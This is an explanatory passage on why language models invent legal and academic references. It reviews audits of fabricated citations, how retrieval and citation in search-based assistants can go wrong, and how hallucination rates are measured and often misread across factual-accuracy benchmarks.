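Here q is the conversation so far, and the dots stand for q and all the earlier parts of the citation. Schwartz had asked for federal cases about airlines, which makes an airline a likely defendant and a passenger's surname a likely plaintiff. The Federal Reporter publishes federal appeals decisions, so it is a likely reporter to cite. Volume 925 contains decisions from 2019, so that year becomes likely once the model has written the volume number. Each part can fit the ones before it even if no such case exists, because the formula has no term for whether the case is real.

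If there were 50 plausible surnames, 20 airlines, 300 volumes and 1,300 pages to choose from, they would make 390 million equally plausible citations. Courts have decided only a tiny fraction of that many airline cases. Unless a model has memorised a particular citation, it is very unlikely to produce a real one by combining plausible parts.

Castel looked up what the law reports actually contain at the places ChatGPT gave. The brief cited *Varghese*, *Miller*, *Petersen* and *Zicherman*. *Holliday* and *BDC 56* come from the invented *Varghese* opinion, which also cites *Zicherman*:

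| Citation from ChatGPT | Case actually printed there |
|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, from page 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from page 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |
| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, from page 121 (D.D.C. 2012) |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, from page 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
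| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, from page 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) |
| *In re BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th*, from page 455 (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

The year fits the volume in every row. Law reports come out in order, so a model can learn which year goes with which volume, as Haiku apparently had for the journal *Polymer*. The names and page numbers, which follow no such pattern, don't match.

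*Zicherman* and *BDC 56* are also the names of real cases. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 U.S. 217, in 1996, and the real *BDC 56*, 330 F.3d 111, is from 2003. ChatGPT's citations for both have the correct volume number but the wrong series, and the year fits the wrong series. ChatGPT may have recalled the name and volume, guessed the series, and then chosen a page, court and year to fit that series. Nobody has traced the computation inside that model, and two matching volume numbers could be a coincidence, but the errors are what one would expect if it filled in each citation one part at a time.

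The opinion also gives the correct citation for *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a Supreme Court case on the treaty that preceded the Montreal Convention, but the words it quotes don't appear in that case. Courts and lawyers cite such a case often, always with the same numbers, so the model has many chances to learn the sequence.

A language model can also invent a reference to a research paper by combining plausible details. The topic suggests words for the title, the title suggests people who publish in that field, and together these suggest a journal and a year. A reader who knows the field may find the reference especially convincing, since the named researchers could easily have written such a paper.

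### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated how many such references get into research papers. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published journal articles.

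The team extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues of research, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed items that were probably not academic works, such as web pages, and cleaned up titles the software had extracted incorrectly. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the team looked up on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if it had a matching record there, or if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title.

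Some real works still fail this test, because they are obscure or the reference is garbled. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any individual reference as invented. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and they treat that earlier share as the normal level of error:

estimated invented references = unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the pre-2023 rate

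Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 0.6% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 1% are unmatched now. Among a million references, that makes 10,000 − 6,000 = 4,000 fabricated ones, though nobody could tell which of the 10,000 unmatched references they are.

For 2025 the estimate is 146,932 invented references across the four collections. The data end in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued for the rest of the year. These are the estimates for August alone:

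| Collection | Subjects | Share of references invented | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and life sciences | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references were unmatched, rather than from a few papers with mostly fake references. We would expect this if authors ask a model for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and don't check them all. The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by one author or a small team. Authors who cited nonexistent work had published much less before 2023 than others in the same field, 62% less on arXiv and 27% less in PubMed Central. But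 experienced researchers can also cite invented references. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, Cho Kyung-hyun, a leading AI researcher at New York University, apologised publicly for invented references in a paper he had co-written for the conference NeurIPS.

When invented references name real researchers, they also tend to favor prominent ones. On arXiv, the people listed as authors in invented references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. Those who did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have a male name. This fits the way a model fills in a reference. Well-known researchers' names appear often in training text about their subject, so a model is likely to list them as authors on that subject, even when the paper does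 not exist.

Few of these references seem to get caught before publication. The team estimates that 78.8% of them pass arXiv's moderators, who don't check reference lists systematically. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references remained.

The method assumes that nothing except hallucination raised the unmatched share after 2022. A change in how authors format references, or more citations of works outside the catalogues, would be counted as hallucination. But the rise is steep and appears in all four collections, and within arXiv it is larger in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Other errors lead to an undercount. For instance, if several papers copy the same invented title, Google Scholar may show it as a frequently cited work,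 and the audit would then count it as real.

### Other counts

Researchers agree more that fictitious references are increasing than on how common they are. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing, published between January 2023 and March 2026. According to *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026), the team used only references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and compared each cited title with catalogue records. They found suspicious references in 6.3 of every 10,000 papers in 2023 and in 23 of every 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts examined a random sample of 400 suspicious references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

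The audit found 1,135 suspicious references in total, or about one in 19,000, a far lower rate than Zhao and colleagues found. The DOI requirement is a likely reason, since a reference to a paper that doesn't exist often has no DOI and so would not be counted. The two audits also differ on which fields had the highest rates. Physics had the highest rate in Topaz's data, more than twice that of computer science.

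Topaz's group also examined medical and life-science papers in PubMed and reported that the share with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

*Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells tools for detecting bad references, produced a higher estimate. According to El Comercio's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían contener citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial*, they screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, examined the 100 most suspicious by hand, and confirmed that 65 cited at least one nonexistent publication. That is about 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. Grounded AI has a commercial interest in a high estimate, but the estimate could also be too low, because the researchers counted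 only papers they had checked by hand.

These errors are probably easiest to find in science, because it has catalogues to check against. Zhao and colleagues expect the same problem to be more common in legal filings and government or company reports. They cite a *New York Times* article from April 2026 in which a top law firm attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations, nearly three years after the *Mata* ruling. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving invented material from AI tools. It includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem, so it doesn't measure the share of all filings that contain invented cases.

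### The same test on newer models

Experiments between 2023 and 2025 found that models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they gave, depending on the model, the subject and the wording of the request. In one 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55% of the references were fake. Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) describes an economics test from spring 2025 in which models with web access still invented references.

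These rates no longer hold, at least for the best models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference when given Walters and Wilder's prompts, but Queen and Zou add that "some models still do".

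For each claim, Queen and Zou fitted a trend across the models by release date and compared its value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original study. They call a claim expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired, including the one about invented references. Another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger.

Models can still invent references when the effect is labelled "expired". If the effect is simply the share of fake references, a trend line at 11%, which is a fifth of 55%, would still qualify. The label also describes the trend across all the models, and an individual model can be much worse.

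The claims that had only weakened include the reversal curse, invented names for software packages, and hallucinations in niche subjects. Newer models may therefore have become reliable about references on familiar topics sooner than on obscure ones. Walters and Wilder's prompts aren't enough to test this, because they are a fixed set that doesn't represent everything people ask for.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays *Nature*'s report on the analysis and notes that the analysis has not been peer reviewed. Queen and Zou published it as a web page on 2 November 2026. In a blog post about the work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) argues that months of review would probably have made the results out of date. That is a fair reason to publish quickly, but other researchers still need to repeat the test before anyone relies on the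 exact numbers.

### Why the papers got worse while the models got better

UA.News also quotes Topaz's explanation for the rise in invented references, which is that more people now use language models, including older ones. The number that reach print depends on how many references authors take from models as well as on how many of those are fake. An example with invented numbers shows how the total can grow while the models improve:

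| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| References that authors take from models | 1 million | 20 million |
| Share of them that are fake | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the fakes that authors miss | 10% | 10% |
| Fake references in print | 50,000 | 200,000 |

The models in this example make up references a fifth as often, yet four times as many fakes appear in print. Authors may also check less carefully once most references turn out to be real, and so miss a larger share of the fakes.

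Timing matters at least as much. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz's in March 2026. Nobody could have used a model released in September 2026 to write any of those papers. Many authors had also finished writing months before publication, with whatever model they had then, and not everyone uses the latest one. The audits therefore say little about the newest models. (Studies of the models themselves have a similar delay. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) reports that published research often covers models that are already out of date.)

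People at work also ask for references in ways that a standard test may not cover. A request for a short literature review leaves the model free to choose works it knows well, but Schwartz wanted decisions supporting one legal argument. Avianca's lawyers said he had cited no existing authority for it. If none existed, the only honest reply was that the model knew of no such case, and each request for "more cases" made that reply less likely. An author who wants a source for a sentence they have already written makes the same kind of request.

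If the newest models are as reliable in ordinary use as in the retest, audits of papers written from late 2026 onwards should find fewer invented references. The drop could be slow, because researchers copy references from one another. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. An author who looks up an invented title there may find it listed and conclude that the paper is real.

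Language models can also pick up these entries, since developers train them on many of the same open-access papers. If enough papers repeat an invented reference, a future model could learn it the way it learns a real one and give the same authors, title and year every time.

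## Answers written from web search results

An assistant that searches the web has less need to invent a reference, because it has the titles and addresses of real pages in its context. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can still misreport what is on a real page it cites.

### From the question to the links

Suppose someone asks an assistant what it costs to hire the hall at the town library in Ashby, an invented place, on a Saturday evening. The model has to detect that the question needs a search, then write a query such as "Ashby library hall hire price". This query leaves out "Saturday", and there may be several towns called Ashby.

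A search engine returns a list of pages, and software fetches a few. If a library publishes its prices in a PDF that the software can't open, the assistant may end up with a two-year-old blog post instead.

The software then cuts the pages into passages and keeps the most relevant ones. It can look for shared keywords, or it can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A passage's score is the sum of the products of its numbers (d) and the question's numbers (q):

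$$s(q, d) = \sum_i q_i \, d_i$$

If each text is represented by only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a price list at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against a history of the library at (1, 0). A high score means a passage is about the right subject, but it may not contain the answer. Splitting a page into passages can also separate a price from the heading that explains it, so one passage might contain "£60" and "£90" but not the line that identifies £90 as the weekend rate.

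The chosen passages go into the model's context with their web addresses, and the model writes its answer. It may copy the wrong price, or add a plausible detail from its weights that none of the pages contain, such as a refundable deposit. It also writes the links, and may cite the wrong page for a correct price.

If the query, the fetching, the choice of passages, the answer and the links were each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five would be right only 77% of the time. Even then, the page could be out of date.

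### How a model copies from its context

Attention heads do the copying. The best understood are induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in detail in 2022. They supply the step missing from the attribution graph in which the model adds "Sally" after a second "Aunt". A head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Sally" includes information about "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer finds that position and raises the score of its token, "Sally". This works for almost any pair of tokens, so a model can copy a name it never saw in training.

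But an answer rarely repeats the wording of the page, so the model has to find the right token by its meaning. In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text, asked models about it, and looked for attention heads that focused on exactly the token the model was copying. Fewer than 5% of the heads did this regularly, and the researchers named them retrieval heads. When they switched these heads off, the models failed to find the sentence and made up answers. Switching off other heads at random did not have this effect.

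An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns these scores into weights, just as it turns next-token scores into probabilities. Suppose a retrieval head gives the library's Saturday price, "90", a score of 4 and the weekday price, "60", a score of 3. If we ignore all other positions, 73% of the head's attention goes to the Saturday price and 27% to the weekday price. Without a heading distinguishing the two prices, they might get equal scores, and the model could easily copy the wrong one.

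### When a page contradicts the weights

Attention heads add what they copy, and MLP layers add recalled facts, to the same running total, and the two can conflict. Suppose a page gives Porto as a scientist's birthplace, which adds 3 to the score for Porto. If she is famous and the weights add 5 for Lisbon, the model will answer Lisbon 88% of the time at temperature 1, counting only these two cities. If she is obscure and the weights add only 1, it will answer Porto 88% of the time.

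Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou measured such conflicts in *ClashEval* (2024). They asked six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and supplied texts in which they had altered the answer. Models that had answered correctly without the text adopted the false answer more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered figure was very far from the correct one, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. This is consistent with recall and the supplied text both contributing to one total, although the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings.

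Developers can train a model to rely more on retrieved documents, but no fixed preference is right for every question. An assistant asked who won yesterday's election should trust a news page over what it learned in training, but if a search returns a satirical article, it should trust its training instead.

### What search fixes

Search is most useful when the answer is a short fact stated on some page. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search. With its reasoning mode and web search, it reached 95.1%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that score as a sign that the benchmark has become too easy for models with search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves little room for a higher score.

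Google's FACTS benchmark has separate parts for answering from memory and answering with search. These are the scores from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |

The two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't exactly measure the effect of search. A low score from memory can also partly reflect questions the model declined to answer. But all three models did better with search, and the model with the lowest score from memory had the most room to improve.

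Models hallucinate partly because some facts are rare in their training text or too recent to appear in it, and search can supply those facts. Search is especially useful for subjects a model knows only partly. In a side test of short questions without search, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when asked about an invented artwork or research paper than about a real but obscure one.

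Search can't find a birthday that is on no web page, and a model given the right document may still not follow it. In the part of FACTS that tests whether an answer sticks to a supplied document, the same three models scored between 62.1% and 69.6%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) likewise reports that models often add unsupported or contradictory statements even when the relevant text is in the context.

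### Checking the claim as well as the reference

HalluHard, a benchmark built by Fan and colleagues, tests longer answers, where this problem is harder to spot. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

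To check an answer in law, research or medicine, a language model extracts the claims with their citations. Software picks five claims at random, and a judging model searches for each cited source, opening full web pages and PDFs when necessary. It checks whether the source exists and matches the details given (reference grounding), and whether it supports the claim (content grounding). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. A claim that the source supports only in part counts against the model being tested, but admitting uncertainty does not.

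The researchers give an example of a claim that passes the first check and fails the second. A model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but says that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the link led to a real paper on the right subject would miss the error.

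Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judging model looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and a single one makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. To save money, the researchers used only 100 questions in each of the other three fields. These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search |
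|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The benefit varied, and in two cases the rate was slightly higher with search.

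These rates are much higher than users would normally see, because the researchers chose difficult subjects and applied strict rules. The judging model also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers, and the model's verdicts matched their joint verdicts on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

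### Why unsupported claims survive the search

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report that Opus's reference failures fell with search from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, a drop of about four fifths, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a drop of about two thirds. GPT-5.2's content failures fell by less than a third.

Part of the improvement in content comes from the references. The judging instructions that the researchers published for law count a claim with a failed reference as a content failure too, and they describe the instructions for research as similar. Subtracting the first rate from the second therefore gives a rough estimate of how often a model cited a real source for something the source did not support:

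| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Real source, unsupported claim (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45% |

By this estimate, search hardly changed how often GPT-5.2 attached an unsupported claim to a real paper. Nearly all of the model's improvement came from no longer citing nonexistent papers or getting the details of real ones wrong.

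A model can get a reference right by copying the title, authors and year from a list of search results. To describe the paper's findings correctly, it needs the relevant passage, which is often deep inside a PDF. Fan and colleagues say the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they retrieved. A model may then have only an abstract or a few lines from the search engine, and it can fill in the rest from its weights. It also recalls titles better than findings, since many web pages repeat a paper's title but few describe its details.

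Claude Opus also cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in content failures. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarise than a paper, so if they are right, Opus's better score doesn't show that it read its sources more carefully.

### Mistakes that return in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. By the third turn, the context includes the model's two earlier answers, and attention heads can copy a false reference from them as easily as a price from a web page. In the research conversations, Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from the first answer reappeared later. Without search or reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave 166 wrong references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them, or about 20%. Opus repeated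 10 of 256, or about 4%.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. This probably explains part of it, but Opus repeated too few references for copying alone to explain much. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific. In programming, where later questions tended to narrow to a single function or bug, the rate fell with each turn.

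### How assistants handle the news

News is a natural use for search because a model's weights contain nothing about today's events. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well assistants report news (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs, and their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers.

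At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of answers. ASIS International reports that 81% of answers had a problem if minor ones are included.

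Gemini raises these averages considerably. The EBU found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The assistants also differ in which pages they find and how they display links, so the study can't separate the language model's mistakes from those made elsewhere in the product.

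The journalists were judging services that compete with their employers for an audience, and the EBU was using the results to press regulators for action. But the journalists also knew the stories well, which makes them good at noticing an altered quotation or an old fact presented as current. In a smaller BBC study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about the BBC's news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the later study was 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly because the assistants change quickly.

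### Links added after the fact

A link to a page that fully supports the answer doesn't prove that the model got the answer there. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model can answer "Berlin" from its weights, then cite a supplied document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is not faithful because the model did not use the document to produce the answer. If the model instead cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it, the citation is not correct either. Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalization.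 Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for pages to attach to it.

The researchers looked for it in Command R+, a Cohere model that is trained to answer from documents and writes its own citations. Cohere's standard instructions have the model write its answer without citations, then again with them. The researchers gave it real questions that people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited one document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again.

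When researchers added the phrase to the end of a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of the 936 cases where it made the same statement again, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had rated as relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. Adding a bare phrase to a document doesn't provide evidence for the statement, so the model apparently placed some of its citations by matching words.

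Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that it added after producing its answer. They acknowledge that adding text might change how the model arrives at its answer, and they tested only one model.

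The result still matters for interpreting HalluHard, in which Fan and colleagues treat a citation that passes their checks as evidence that the model drew on the cited document. A model could also pass by recalling a fact and then finding a page that agrees with it. A stronger test would change the fact in the document and see whether the answer changes too. Wallat and colleagues propose this as one condition of a faithful citation, but note that the model may instead switch to another source or to its memory.

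Whether the model used the page it links to matters little to someone confirming a single date, since a page that supports the date does so either way. It matters more when the source is a long court judgment or medical guideline, because few readers can check the whole document and many will assume from the link that the answer came from it.

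## How often models make things up, and how it is measured

Suppose two language models each answer 100 factual questions without web search. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and declines to answer 5. Model B gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and declines 50. Which of them does better depends on the measure, and testers use all of these:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
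| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 50% | 30% | A |
| Error rate: wrong answers out of all questions | 45% | 20% | B |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 29% | B |
| Right answers out of questions attempted | 53% | 60% | B |
| Net score: right answers minus wrong ones | 5 | 10 | B |
| F-score | 51% | 40% | A |

The F-score combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are right. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number attempted. For A, this is 100/195.

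The term "hallucination rate" has more than one meaning. In OpenAI's post about their research, Kalai and colleagues use it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which gives A a rate of 45%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from a company that compares AI models, uses it for wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. This gives A a rate of 90%. The second rate describes what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, and it can rise even as the model improves. If A learned the answers to the five questions it declined, it would make no new errors, but its rate would rise to 100%.

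### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. A language model grades every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that the reasoning models may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know something.

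In September 2025, OpenAI used the benchmark to show what accuracy hides. These are its figures for an older model and a newer one, with a last row calculated from the others:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

Ranking models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave wrong answers almost three times as often. The figures in the later *Nature* article differ by a few points but show the same trade-off.

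In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. They kept 1,000 questions, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected answers on which sources conflicted. On it, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, according to *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*. It was therefore right on about 19% of all questions and wrong on 16%. The 19% alone would make the model look poor, because it doesn't show how seldom the model gave a false answer. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 70.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of its own test results.

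Both versions are meant to test recall, but people often quote scores from models that could search the web. Search nearly doubled GPT-5's SimpleQA score, so a score is hard to interpret unless the tester says whether search was on. Neither version tests long answers, where a model might get the main date right but invent the surrounding details.

### Questions about people

PersonQA, another OpenAI test, tests models on publicly available facts about people. It became well known in April 2025, when OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the older o1. The new model also gave more right answers, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Many commentators nonetheless took the higher hallucination rate as a sign that reasoning had made models less truthful. OpenAI has not published the questions,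 so outsiders can't check them or repeat the test.

The software researcher Martin Monperrus avoided the problem of unreliable reference answers by asking models about himself. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), he asked models released over several years for his biography and marked every false statement by hand. Thirteen models made no mistakes, but GPT-4 gave the wrong year of birth and Grok 4 listed prizes he never won.

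Counting false statements favours short answers, though. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while the open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten errors in a biography eight times as long. One Qwen model avoided the question by replying that no widely recognised figure had that name. Monperrus also asked each model only once, so a model with no errors may have avoided them by chance.

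### A test that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis built its benchmark, AA-Omniscience, around the net score. Models answer without search or documents, and the team kept only questions that were difficult for leading models at the time (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The original version had 6,000 questions, written by a language model, on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities.

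The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines everything gets 0. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis measured all of these:

| Date | Highest-scoring model | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
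| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| 1 November 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

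These scores hide very different habits. Where the company gives two measures for the same model, simple arithmetic gives the rest. Carbon's hallucination rate, for example, was 11%. If c is the percentage of questions it got right, then

$$c - 0.11\,(100 - c) = 54$$

and c is about 59. The same method works for two other models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
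|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Carbon's row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Fable answered more questions correctly than any other model but gave over four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A model that got 77% right and 23% wrong would have the same net score as Carbon, but its users would encounter far more errors.

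News reports often mix these measures up. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the best net score, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon must have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly, because its net score wasn't in the top three. Carbon lost points mostly by declining hard questions rather than answering them wrongly, but the article treats its score of 54 out of 100 as a sign that models are still unreliable.

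arrowtsx (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post from June, makes a similar mistake in its summary line. It states that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2, an open model, because their rates were 86% and 28%. Those are shares of the questions each model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 would have given three times as many wrong answers only if both models had got about the same number of questions right.

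A very low hallucination rate can also reflect how little a model has learned. On 5 September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion weights. It must have given wrong answers to very few of the questions it didn't get right. Kalai and colleagues explain why avoiding wrong answers may be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one that has learned a little has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

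Anthropic uses the net score too. On its internal 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult human-written questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The other 27% of its answers were wrong, giving a net score of about 33.

None of this grading gives partial credit for a hedged answer. The answer "probably 1962, but I'm not certain" gets the same mark as 1962 stated as fact, even though the hedge would help a reader decide whether to check.

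### Whole replies and documents

Most replies contain more than one fact, so testers have to decide whether to count false claims or replies that contain a mistake. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the safety report published with the model, gives both figures, according to the AI news site AIgazine. With reasoning on, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of replies contained at least one major error.

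The two figures can both be true because small risks accumulate. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one false claim among n is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^n$$

which is about 15% for a reply with 20 claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination in ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI had Astra answer again and checked whether the reply contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason.

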